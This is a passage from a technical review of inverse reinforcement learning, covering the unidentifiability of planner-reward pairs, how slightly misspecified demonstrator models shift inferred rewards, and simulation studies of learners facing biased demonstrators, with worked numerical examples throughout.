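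The NIPS reviewer pointed out that a place among the simplest pairs means little if c is large, because the number of pairs within a given distance of the minimum grows exponentially with that distance, and asked for an upper bound. The later version gives no number and leaves the acceptable size of c to intuition.

Penalizing running time as well as length does not help much. The greedy planner is slow because it computes the student's policy once for every action it compares. The indifferent planner computes it only once, so the indifferent pair remains among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy pair remains among the simplest if its planner can read the reward's source code and take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the greedy pair has a trivial planner and the indifferent pair has a trivial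 reward.

Asking the student does not solve the problem either, because the answers are part of the behavior. *Learning human preferences* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) extends this point to psychology papers and even to the complete policies of all humans. Given all this evidence, a learner could still explain it by assuming that everyone is perfectly rational and that people say and write things for their effect, as a dishonest politician does.

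Looking inside the person's head is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. A printout of Alice's algorithm would show which reward she has if the money-seeking version estimated her chances from the cards and the flattering version estimated them from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to know what the algorithm's variables stand for, and the variables in a brain are not labeled.

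### How this differs from ordinary reward ambiguity

Rewards are ambiguous even when the learner knows the planner. If the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equation, adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the policy unchanged. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from a single environment can narrow the reward down further.

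One member of this family is the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust mention as a trivial reward that fits any behavior perfectly. A student who goes out on 27% of evenings would get −1.31 for going out and −0.31 for writing. Under this reward, the value of every state is log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect the choice and the soft planner reproduces the policy. This pair is much like the greedy one, except that its planner is standard.

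New environments can reduce this ambiguity, as in the work of Villin and colleagues. If a student writes every evening, the learner can't tell whether the student enjoys writing or wants a finished draft. In an environment that deletes each draft overnight, only a student who enjoys writing will continue. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish this kind of ambiguity from the harmless kind that comes from rescaling a reward, and show that the number of environments needed to remove the former grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that, for demonstrators who follow the soft Bellman equation, two environments are typically enough if their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way.

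These results also depend on knowing the planner. If a student keeps writing because they want the draft and wrongly believe it will survive the night, a learner that assumes the student knows the draft will be lost concludes that the student enjoys writing. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for several experts in different environments, but acknowledges that real people do not follow its idealized model.

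Extra environments can rule out some planner-reward pairs even when the planner is unknown. If the reward for an action in a given state must be the same in every environment, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs both fail once the student responds to a change in the dynamics by acting differently in the same state. The indifferent planner still fits the behavior because it can return a different fixed policy for each environment. The sign-flipped pair also fits because its minus signs cancel in every environment.

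A similar problem affects the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds that a person prefers one output to another as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the real difference in reward, β is the attention the person gives to that comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. As in the Boltzmann model, β and Δ affect choices only through their product, so a weak preference may reflect a large difference that the person barely noticed. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits the data, given suitable values of attention and defaults, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help.

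### Why people seem to manage it

People still infer each other's preferences every day. They recognize that the student misjudged the work, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that, since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A learner could use them too, and people's agreement about one another's errors is one possible source of data about them.

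Shared judgments can still be wrong. Armstrong suggests that people interpret others partly by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto them, so people with similar minds would agree whether or not they were right. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. An assistant instead attributes preferences to a person in order to satisfy those preferences, so predicting the person's behavior correctly can't show that it attributed the right ones.

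How much information a designer would have to supply beyond behavior is an open question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, give the learner a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences, not just as more behavior. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and that it may have more in common with some preferences than with other biases, such as hindsight bias. The learner would then go wrong whenever it moved beyond its labeled examples.

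In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so the difference could help expose a bias. Martin expects this to reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but not to zero. Someone still has to decide that the student's approval of starting early is a better guide to the student's reward than the decision to go out.

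IRL can still work where a simple model of error is roughly right. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, which he contrasts with designing a city or running a company. For harder cases, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) interprets the theorem as leaving a choice between assuming a model of how people act and learning one from behavior whose reward is already known. Learning the model requires fewer assumptions about psychology, but whoever labels the data has to know what the people in it wanted.

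## Theorems on how far a slightly wrong demonstrator model moves the inferred reward

A reward learner needs a model of the demonstrator, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. If a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward, every improvement in the model makes reward inference more reliable, but if a tiny error can reverse the inferred reward, misspecification may be impossible to overcome in practice. Theorems support both possibilities, and they are compatible because they allow different rewards and measure the error differently.

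### A standard for getting the reward right

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a demonstrator model as a function from rewards to policies, which makes it a planner in the sense used so far. The learner assumes a model f, but the person acts according to a different model g. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and returns some reward R_h that explains it:

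f(R_h) = g(R*)

As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the learner sees the exact policy.

R_h can be right in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it has the same optimal policies as R*, so an assistant that fully optimizes R_h does what is best for the person. In the stronger sense, it ranks all policies in the same order as R*, which helps an assistant that has to choose among imperfect policies. The model f is robust to g if every reward the learner might return is right in the chosen sense, whatever R* happens to be. (The definition also requires that f give the right answer when it is correct, and that g never produce a policy that is impossible under f.)

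Any f that meets the first of those requirements is robust to a bias exactly when the biased person acts like an unbiased person whose reward is equivalent to their own, meaning that it gives the same optimal policies or the same ranking of policies.

### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate applied this test to the three most common models:

| Model the learner assumes | When the ranking of policies stays right | When the optimal policy stays right |
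|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Only if the person also follows a Boltzmann model, with any β | If, in every state, the best actions are the ones the person takes most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only if the person also maximizes causal entropy, with any weight on entropy | No simple condition |
| Perfect optimality | Under no misspecification | Under no misspecification |

Behavior depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a learner that assumes the wrong β infers a rescaled reward, which ranks policies in the same order.

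Rescaling the reward does matter for some uses, though. Villin and colleagues judge an inferred reward by the noisy policy that maximizes it together with an entropy bonus, and that policy depends on the reward's scale. They show that, for small mismatches, the extra loss from a wrong β is at most proportional to (β_true/β_assumed − 1)². A 20% error can therefore cause about four times as much loss as a 10% error, and collecting more demonstrations does not remove the loss. Scale also matters when an assistant weighs the inferred reward against a cost in money. If the learner has doubled the reward, the assistant will spend twice as much as it should to obtain it.

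A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers the right optimal policy if the demonstrator takes the best action in each state more often than any other. This is because any policy that gives every action some probability fits a Boltzmann model with suitable values, and under those values the most frequent action is the best one. If writing is best and a student writes on 55% of the evenings, the learner finds the right optimal policy, whatever makes the student go out on the other 45%. The maximum causal entropy model lacks this property because its demonstrator also values having options. That demonstrator will often pass up an option worth 2 to reach a state with ten options worth 1 each, since that state's soft value is 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3.

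Some false beliefs also satisfy the condition. In the risky-route example, suppose the goal is worth θ = 6, the safe option is worth 4, β = 1 and the real success probability is 0.5. A demonstrator who believes the probability is 0.6 values the route at 3.6 and takes it 40% of the time. The learner infers θ = 7.2, which is too high, but values the route at 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6 and still recommends the safe option. The recommendation stays right until the believed probability passes two thirds.

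This guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the assistant later has to choose between reaching the goal for certain and getting something worth 7, it will wrongly choose the goal. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard demonstrator models can guarantee the right optimal policy under new dynamics, even when the model is correct.

The guarantee also has to hold for every possible reward, and a false belief about the dynamics always fails that requirement. If the believed probability is 0.6, the demonstrator usually takes the risky route whenever θ is above 6.67, although the safe option is better until θ reaches 8, so the learner recommends the wrong option for values in between. If the believed probability is 0.51, the range shrinks to values between 7.84 and 8, and the mistake lowers expected reward by at most 0.08. A slightly false belief does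 little harm here because θ is the only unknown part of the reward.

### How a one-point error can reverse a preference

Learners often fit much more flexible rewards. These can differ by the terms in Φ described earlier, which leave the policy unchanged. Adding such terms is known as potential shaping:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The number Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Shaping adds reward when the person enters a state with a high potential and subtracts the same amount when they leave it. These amounts cancel on average for a planner who knows the dynamics, so shaping doesn't change that planner's choices. But the average depends on the dynamics, so the amounts no longer cancel for someone whose beliefs differ even slightly from the true dynamics.

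Suppose a person can sell an insurance contract or decline. The real chance of a claim is 0.5, there is no discounting, and β = 1. Under the first reward, selling and paying a claim each give 0, and declining gives 5. The second reward adds shaping, with a potential of 1,000 in the claim state and 0 in every other state. This adds 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 to the reward for selling and subtracts 1,000 when the person pays a claim. Under both rewards, a person who knows the real chance of a claim values selling at 0 and declines 99.3% of the time, so the learner's model predicts identical behavior.

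A person who believes the chance of a claim is 0.49 still declines 99.3% of the time under the first reward. Under the second, they expect to gain 500 − 490 = 10 from selling, which is 5 more than declining is worth, so they sell 99.3% of the time. If the second reward is the true one, a learner that knows the real odds concludes that the person prefers selling by 5 units, because every reward that fits the behavior implies this. An assistant would then sell contracts, which is worth 0 to the person on average, when declining is worth 5.

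The belief was wrong by one percentage point, but a smaller error would have the same effect with larger amounts. With a potential of 1,000,000, a difference of one in 100,000 in the believed chance is enough. If the learner allows rewards of any size, any error, however small, can reverse some preference.

Discounting works the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives an example in which an agent can go straight to a final state or pass through an intermediate one. Shaping adds a reward on entering the intermediate state and subtracts a larger one on leaving it, much like a loan. Borrowing 950 now and repaying 1,000 at the next step is worth 0 with γ = 0.95, but 10 with γ = 0.94. If the borrower's γ is 0.94 and the learner assumes 0.95, the learner will attribute the borrower's preference for the loan to the reward.

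In their first paper, Skalse and Abate proved that, for nearly every plausible model of the demonstrator, a reward inferred with the wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policy. The discount result excludes environments where actions have no effect. Their later work showed that, in the worst case, even a small error can leave the inferred ranking of policies dissimilar to the true one, contrary to what they had assumed earlier.

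### How wrong the ranking can become

Showing this requires a measure of distance between rewards. Straight-line distance between rewards, treated as lists of numbers, is a poor choice. It puts R far from 100R, although they rank all policies identically, and 0.001R close to −0.001R, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* uses a distance called STARC instead. The calculation first replaces each of the two rewards being compared with the smallest reward that differs from it only in ways that don't affect the relative value of policies. This removes potential shaping and any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. The calculation then divides each result by its length to remove differences of scale, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results.

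A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If an assistant optimizes one reward instead of the other, its loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

If the discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. A learner that ignored the person and returned a reward of 0 for everything would be at a distance of exactly 0.5 from any reward that ranks some policies above others. So in the worst case, a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor has no better guarantee than one that learns nothing. In the insurance seller example, the distance is 1, because selling and declining are the only options and the learner ranks them in the wrong order.

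Another theorem covers small errors in the policy, whatever their cause. If the assumed model is continuous, as the Boltzmann model is, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1, however small a nonzero difference is allowed between the person's policy and the model's. This is because weak but opposite preferences produce almost the same policy. With β = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.002 chooses tea 50.05% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.95% of the time, so an error of 0.1 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference.

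This theorem is less alarming than the others, because somebody who barely prefers tea loses almost nothing by getting coffee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* also calls rewards close to zero unlikely. But the theorem still applies if rewards must have some minimum size, because large amounts within a reward, like the premium and the claim, can cancel and leave the person almost indifferent.

All of these are worst-case results. A single pair of rewards can break a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost every other reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could remove the bad pairs. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't matter, because discounting then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Limiting rewards to functions of the state and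 action, as most IRL methods do, isn't enough, because the rewards in the insurance example already have that form.

### A bound that shrinks with the error

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying a narrower problem. They describe the reward with parameters θ, possibly a single number, and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred ones θ̃. They assume that a learner with the correct model would recover θ* exactly from the data, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. They measure how wrong the model is using the KL divergence between the person's policy π* and the assumed policy π̃.

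Their first result (Theorem 2) is still negative. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, there is a demonstrator whose policy has a KL divergence below ε from the model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs the demonstrator to fit the dataset. When the reward is θ*, this demonstrator is much more likely than the model predicts to take actions within a tiny interval around each recorded action. These intervals contain all the data but are so narrow that they hardly affect the KL divergence. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ near 0 means that they like low numbers. The only recorded choice is 1, because this person also has an unusual preference for numbers extremely close to 1. The learner infers that θ is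 near 1, when it is actually near 0.

Hong and colleagues rightly consider this case contrived. The quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly, and even a person with that quirk would rarely produce such a dataset. False beliefs, by contrast, change behavior over a whole range of similar actions.

The positive result (Theorem 3) is

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E_{s∼w*}[D(π*(·|s;θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s;θ*))]

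The left side is the squared error, averaged over datasets. On the right, D is the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's in state s, both under the true reward. D is averaged over w*, the distribution of states the person visits, so errors in states they never reach don't count. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log probability of each action, as a function of θ, to curve downward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c.

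With unlimited data, the bound follows from how the model's average negative log probability of the data varies with θ. This function is minimized at θ̃ and has curvature at least c, so its value at θ* exceeds the minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². No model can fit better than the person's real policy, and the assumed model at θ* fits worse than that policy by exactly the KL divergence, so the excess is at most the KL divergence. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

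The bound's usefulness depends on c. In the original risky-route example, the learner inferred 10.8 instead of 6, an error of 4.8, and the KL divergence is 0.62 nats. If θ can be anything from 0 to 12, c is only 0.0044, because at the low end the model predicts that the person will almost never take the route, and small changes in θ hardly change that prediction. The bound then limits the error to 16.7, which is more than the whole range of θ. Between 6 and 10.8 the curvature is at least 0.040, and using that value as c gives a limit of 5.6, close to the actual error.

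The assumption can also fail outright, as in a grid of nine cells that Hong and colleagues describe, where the probability of going up grows with the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is optimal for θ below 4 and above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could have a θ in either range, so the curve has two low points instead of one, and a small change in the data can move the estimate from one to the other.

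For a false belief about the dynamics, Corollary 4 bounds the KL divergence itself:

average KL divergence ≤ 2|A|R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest size a reward can have. Δ_P measures the false belief. For each state and action, add up the differences between the believed and assumed probabilities of all next states, and take the largest total. A person who believes in a 51% chance of success when the real chance is 50% has a Δ_P of 0.02. A similar bound for short-sighted people is proportional to the error in the discount factor.

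These bounds guarantee that the error disappears as the belief approaches the truth, but they are loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.9, that one-point error gives a limit of 20 nats per choice, a likelihood ratio of almost 500 million.

### Tests with simulated and real demonstrators

Since the assumptions are hard to check directly, Hong and colleagues tested whether the error shrinks as predicted. They first used three versions of the earlier slippery grid. Each had a reward of 1 in a different place and a distant goal worth an unknown θ > 1. The demonstrator had to avoid lava and underestimated, to varying degrees, the 30% risk of slipping. The researchers computed the policies and errors exactly instead of sampling demonstrations.

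The error in θ grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences produced small errors. The same false belief caused a larger error in one grid than in the others. The KL divergence also rose fastest in that grid, so it predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. Demonstrators who discounted the future too heavily gave similar results.

The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. θ was the pad's horizontal position, and the simulated pilot misjudged how much acceleration a unit of engine power produces. Pilots who overestimated this acceleration used too little power to reach a pad on the right. Again, the error in the inferred position was smaller when the KL divergence was smaller. The same was true for simulated pilots who had not finished learning the game.

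Finally, 10 people played a version with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modeled them as a mixture of the imitation policy and a near-optimal one. As the share of the imitation policy rose, the inferred pad position became more accurate. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

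This is encouraging but limited evidence about people. The learner's model improved by becoming more like the policy that produced the data, whereas a psychologist's model might improve in some respects and stay wrong in others. Pooling 10 players also obscures each player's consistent mistakes. In all of these tests, the unknown reward was a single number, which is also the favorable case in the risky-route example.

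### Which theorem fits a false belief

The insurance seller example shows how the theorems are related. Suppose first that the reward for selling and the cost of a claim are both unknown. The learner's predictions depend only on the reward for selling minus half the cost of a claim, so adding 500 to the reward and 1,000 to the cost does not change them. The log probability is flat in that direction, so c is 0 and Theorem 3 gives no bound. More generally, strong log-concavity excludes every set of rewards that allows potential shaping, and potential shaping lets Skalse and Abate find a bad pair for any error in the dynamics.

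Now suppose the learner knows that a claim costs 1,000 and only has to infer the reward for selling, which it estimates as 510 instead of 500. By Hong and colleagues' measure this is an error of 10 units, or 2%, but the STARC distance is still 1 because the learner still recommends selling. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because an inferred reward is meant to be used in new environments, and some new environment can always amplify a small difference between rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* objects that a small difference in parameters is then no evidence that the reward is safe to optimize. The objection is right about this example but matters much less for the landing pad, where aiming slightly off center loses little reward.

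The hopeful bound is useful when the person's belief is only slightly false, the designer can reduce the unknown reward to a few numbers that each visibly affect behavior, and small errors in those numbers do little harm. The pessimistic theorems are more useful when the learner fits a flexible reward to many states and actions, or when large gains and losses nearly cancel, as they do in insurance, borrowing and gambling. Villin and colleagues' result on mismatched demonstrators rarely helps with false beliefs. It requires one substitute reward to explain the person's behavior in every environment, but the overconfident demonstrator acts as if θ were 10.8 on the risky route and 6 when the goal is certain.

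Many false beliefs aren't slight. The student who expects to write three pages an evening and writes one has a Δ_P of 2, the largest possible value, so a bound of this kind offers no reassurance. The condition on the most frequent action is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the size of the false belief. A Boltzmann learner will still recommend the right plan for that paper if the student starts early more often than not whenever starting early is best, but not if the student usually starts late.

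## Simulated demonstrators with known biases: the cost of assuming noise

Worst-case theorems don't show how much harm the random-error assumption usually does. To measure that, researchers need a demonstrator whose true reward they know, and they never know a person's. Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter who collected examples of human behavior paired with rewards would have to infer those rewards from what people did or said. A wrong assumption about people's biases would then distort both the inferences being tested and the rewards used to check them. Simulation also lets experimenters give a demonstrator exactly one bias at a chosen strength, which they can't do with a person.

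### Building a bias into the planner

Chan and colleagues start from value iteration, which finds the best plan by applying the Bellman equation over and over until the values settle:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Each simulated bias changes one term. People with an illusion of control overestimate their influence over chance events. To simulate this, the researchers raise the transition probabilities to a power n and rescale them to add up to 1:

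T_n(s′|s,a) ∝ T(s′|s,a)ⁿ

Suppose a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. With n = 2, the demonstrator believes the move works 97% of the time. Values of n below 1 make the demonstrator underestimate how often the move works, and with n = 0.1 it believes the move works only 38% of the time.

Optimists overestimate the chance of whatever outcome they value more:

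T_ω(s′|s,a) ∝ T(s′|s,a) exp(ω[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)])

A negative ω makes the demonstrator a pessimist. On the risky route from the worked calculation, where the real chance of success is 0.5 and the goal is worth 6, a demonstrator with ω = 0.37 is overconfident and believes the chance is 0.9. An optimist's belief also depends on the reward, so the same demonstrator would believe the chance was 0.99 if the goal were worth 12.

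A short-sighted demonstrator applies the update only h times, so it ignores rewards more than h steps away. Other demonstrators have a low γ, discount hyperbolically, weigh losses differently from gains (prospect bias) or care mostly about the best moment of an experience (extremal bias). All these demonstrators always take the action that looks best to them. Only the Boltzmann demonstrator, which Chan and colleagues include for comparison, makes random errors.

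### What the learner loses by assuming noise

The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action led to one of two next states. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each state's reward could take four values, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation errors could not affect the results.

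Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it finally gives to the true reward. A learner that is certain and right scores 0, and one that gives all 64 rewards equal weight scores ln 64, or 4.16. A learner that is confident and wrong can score higher still, with no upper limit.

When the learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored them and kept its prior. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between correctly modeled biases. Wrong models were also very harmful in a simulated driving task.

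In the example of the two closed boxes, evidence can leave a learner worse off. Suppose the learner considers only two rewards, one in which apples are better by 1 unit and one in which pears are. The learner's log loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 2, each pear the demonstrator takes multiplies the odds in favor of pears by e², or 7.4, and each apple divides them by the same factor. The demonstrator prefers apples but mistakes each box for the other, so ten choices include 8.8 pears on average. The odds are then about four million to one against the true reward, and the log loss is 15.

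### How a bias can reveal more than rationality

Chan and colleagues also gave the learner the exact type and strength of each bias. With 30 steps of behavior, every type except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator. The researchers had expected rational demonstrators to be the most informative. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and the Boltzmann model with β = 10.

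One example is a small grid of ice with holes that subtract 10 points and two rewards worth 0 to 4 points each. When the larger reward is worth 4, a rational planner detours around a hole to reach it whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1, so a learner cannot tell from its path which value the smaller reward has. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a learner that models the short horizon can tell the two cases apart.

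The general explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much the policy π reveals about the reward parameters θ:

I(θ;π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π)

H(θ) is the learner's initial uncertainty about the reward, measured as entropy, and H(θ|π) is the uncertainty that remains once it knows the policy. The mutual information is 0 if the demonstrator acts the same way under every reward, and reaches its maximum, ln N, if each of N equally likely rewards produces a different policy.

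Chan and colleagues prove that a rational demonstrator can reveal nothing about the reward in a problem where a Boltzmann demonstrator reveals it exactly. Suppose one action is worth 0 and the other is worth θ, a whole number from 1 to N. A rational demonstrator takes the second action whatever θ is. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be worked out from the policy.

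The proof assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly, but a real learner has to estimate it by counting slips. With β = 1, the demonstrator slips 0.67% of the time if θ is 5 and 0.25% of the time if θ is 6. A learner would typically need to observe more than 1,000 choices to favor the right value by 20 to 1. The example also shows that a demonstrator whose only flaw is random noise can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, because the frequency of slips reflects how much is at stake. Some of the advantage in the random environments may come from this effect, at least for the Boltzmann demonstrator.

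In the driving task, a simulated driver's goal was to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed. The four candidate rewards gave speed different weights, and the learner was given the number of steps the driver planned ahead.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (1.386 before any observation) | Similarity of estimated to true weights | Return from optimizing the estimate |
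|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars under all four rewards, so the learner found out almost nothing about the reward. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The log losses match the uncertainty this would leave. A learner that has narrowed four rewards down to two has a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If one reward produces distinctive behavior and the other three look alike, the average log loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.824. So the short horizon helped the learner answer one yes-or-no question about the weight on speed.

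The last two columns come from a different algorithm, which returns a single estimate of the weights. A similarity of 1 means that the estimate has the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. Chan and colleagues started the algorithm's search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere. The 0.350 is therefore good evidence that the longer horizon hides the reward, but the 0.999 doesn't show that the algorithm would have found the right weights from a different starting point.

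*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) concludes that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit everyone's behavior.

### The right bias at the wrong strength

A designer might know that people are short-sighted without knowing how short-sighted they are. Chan and colleagues therefore tested learners that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength. In many cases these still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Learners that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better than the Boltzmann learner, both when they assumed a low discount factor and the demonstrator had a fixed horizon, and when they assumed a fixed horizon and the demonstrator had a low discount factor.

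This agrees with the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which smaller errors in the model led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. But Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model of the bias; a rough model mainly prevents the worst mistakes.

### Fitting β to the demonstrator

Because Chan and colleagues kept the Boltzmann learner's β at 10, some of the harm they measured may have come from overconfidence rather than the noise model itself. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the learner estimates β instead.

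Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators crossing a 10-by-10 grid of colored tiles, and the learner had to infer how much each color was worth. In a calibration phase, the demonstrator pursued four rewards that the learner already knew, responding five times for each. The learner chose the β that made these responses most likely, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more responses. They compared this fitted learner with a default learner that assumed β = 1 and an oracle that knew the true β or, for biased demonstrators, the true bias. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random.

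For demonstrators who really followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle. It did much better than the default learner when the demonstrators made many errors. Assuming too high a β did far more harm than assuming too low a β. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by an amount L, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−βL)

With L = 2, this limit is 14% for β = 1 but only 0.005% for β = 5. A learner with too high a β can therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake by the demonstrator, while one with too low a β mostly stays uncertain for longer.

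The learner in the grid sees only a few responses and considers only rewards of one fixed overall size, so it cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact therefore doesn't apply here. Villin and colleagues likewise treat a wrong β as a rescaled reward only if the learner's set of possible rewards includes the rescaled reward.

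Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. The fitted learner had lower regret than the default learner when demonstrators were short-sighted or had extremal bias. For demonstrators with both biases at once, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for the oracle. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the gap between the fitted learner and the oracle may be due to chance. In other tests, the oracle often had much lower regret than the fitted learner.

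Fitting β made no difference when demonstrators were optimistic or pessimistic, and regret grew with the strength of the bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β for an optimist varied a lot from one reward to another, so a calibrated value did not carry over. This is probably because an optimist's beliefs change with the reward. When optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model could not fit the behavior well under any candidate reward.

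A good fit does not guarantee success either. For demonstrators with a discount factor of 0.1, β was stable across rewards and the model fitted closely, but the fitted learner did worse than the oracle because too many rewards explained the behavior equally well for it to identify the true one.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven people, who steered a marker across the grid at six steps per second with slippery controls. The true reward was known because the screen showed each person which reward to pursue. Fitting β reduced regret when the learner used people's demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference when people compared two finished routes, which they did almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of response to collect (p = 0.0001), because a wrong β also leads it to choose the less informative kind. This evidence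 is encouraging but limited, because time pressure mostly causes slips, which are the errors that the Boltzmann model describes best.

### Less confidence in the same wrong answer

In the closed-box example, β controls how fast the learner's beliefs move but not their direction. With β = 0.5 instead of 2, each pear multiplies the odds in favor of pears by 1.6 instead of 7.4, so the learner needs 40 choices instead of 10 to become just as sure of the wrong answer.

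Calibration can prevent this, but only if the demonstrator makes the same mistake during calibration. Suppose the learner is given the demonstrator's true preference for apples during calibration, and sees them take pears from the closed boxes 88% of the time. The best fit is β = 0, so the learner ignores later choices and keeps its prior. This is much better than confidently inferring the wrong reward, but the learner can't infer the preference for apples from those choices. If calibration uses open boxes instead, the fitted β is 2, and the learner trusts the closed-box choices completely.

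Some robots use a low β as a warning sign. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot arm estimates β from how well its candidate rewards can explain what a person does, and learns less when none fits. The robot can't determine from a low β whether it lacks the right reward or has the wrong model of the person. More recent methods use several values of β. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets β differ between features of the reward, since a person may attend to some and neglect others. However, it estimates only a low and a high value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β by response when training language models.

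Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that adding more demonstrators doesn't necessarily help. They simulated people crossing a grid with 20 portals. Each person knew about one portal and otherwise took the best route on foot. The researchers measured error as how far the truly best behavior fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. For a maximum entropy learner with β = 1, the error was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20, because most demonstrators ignored any given portal.

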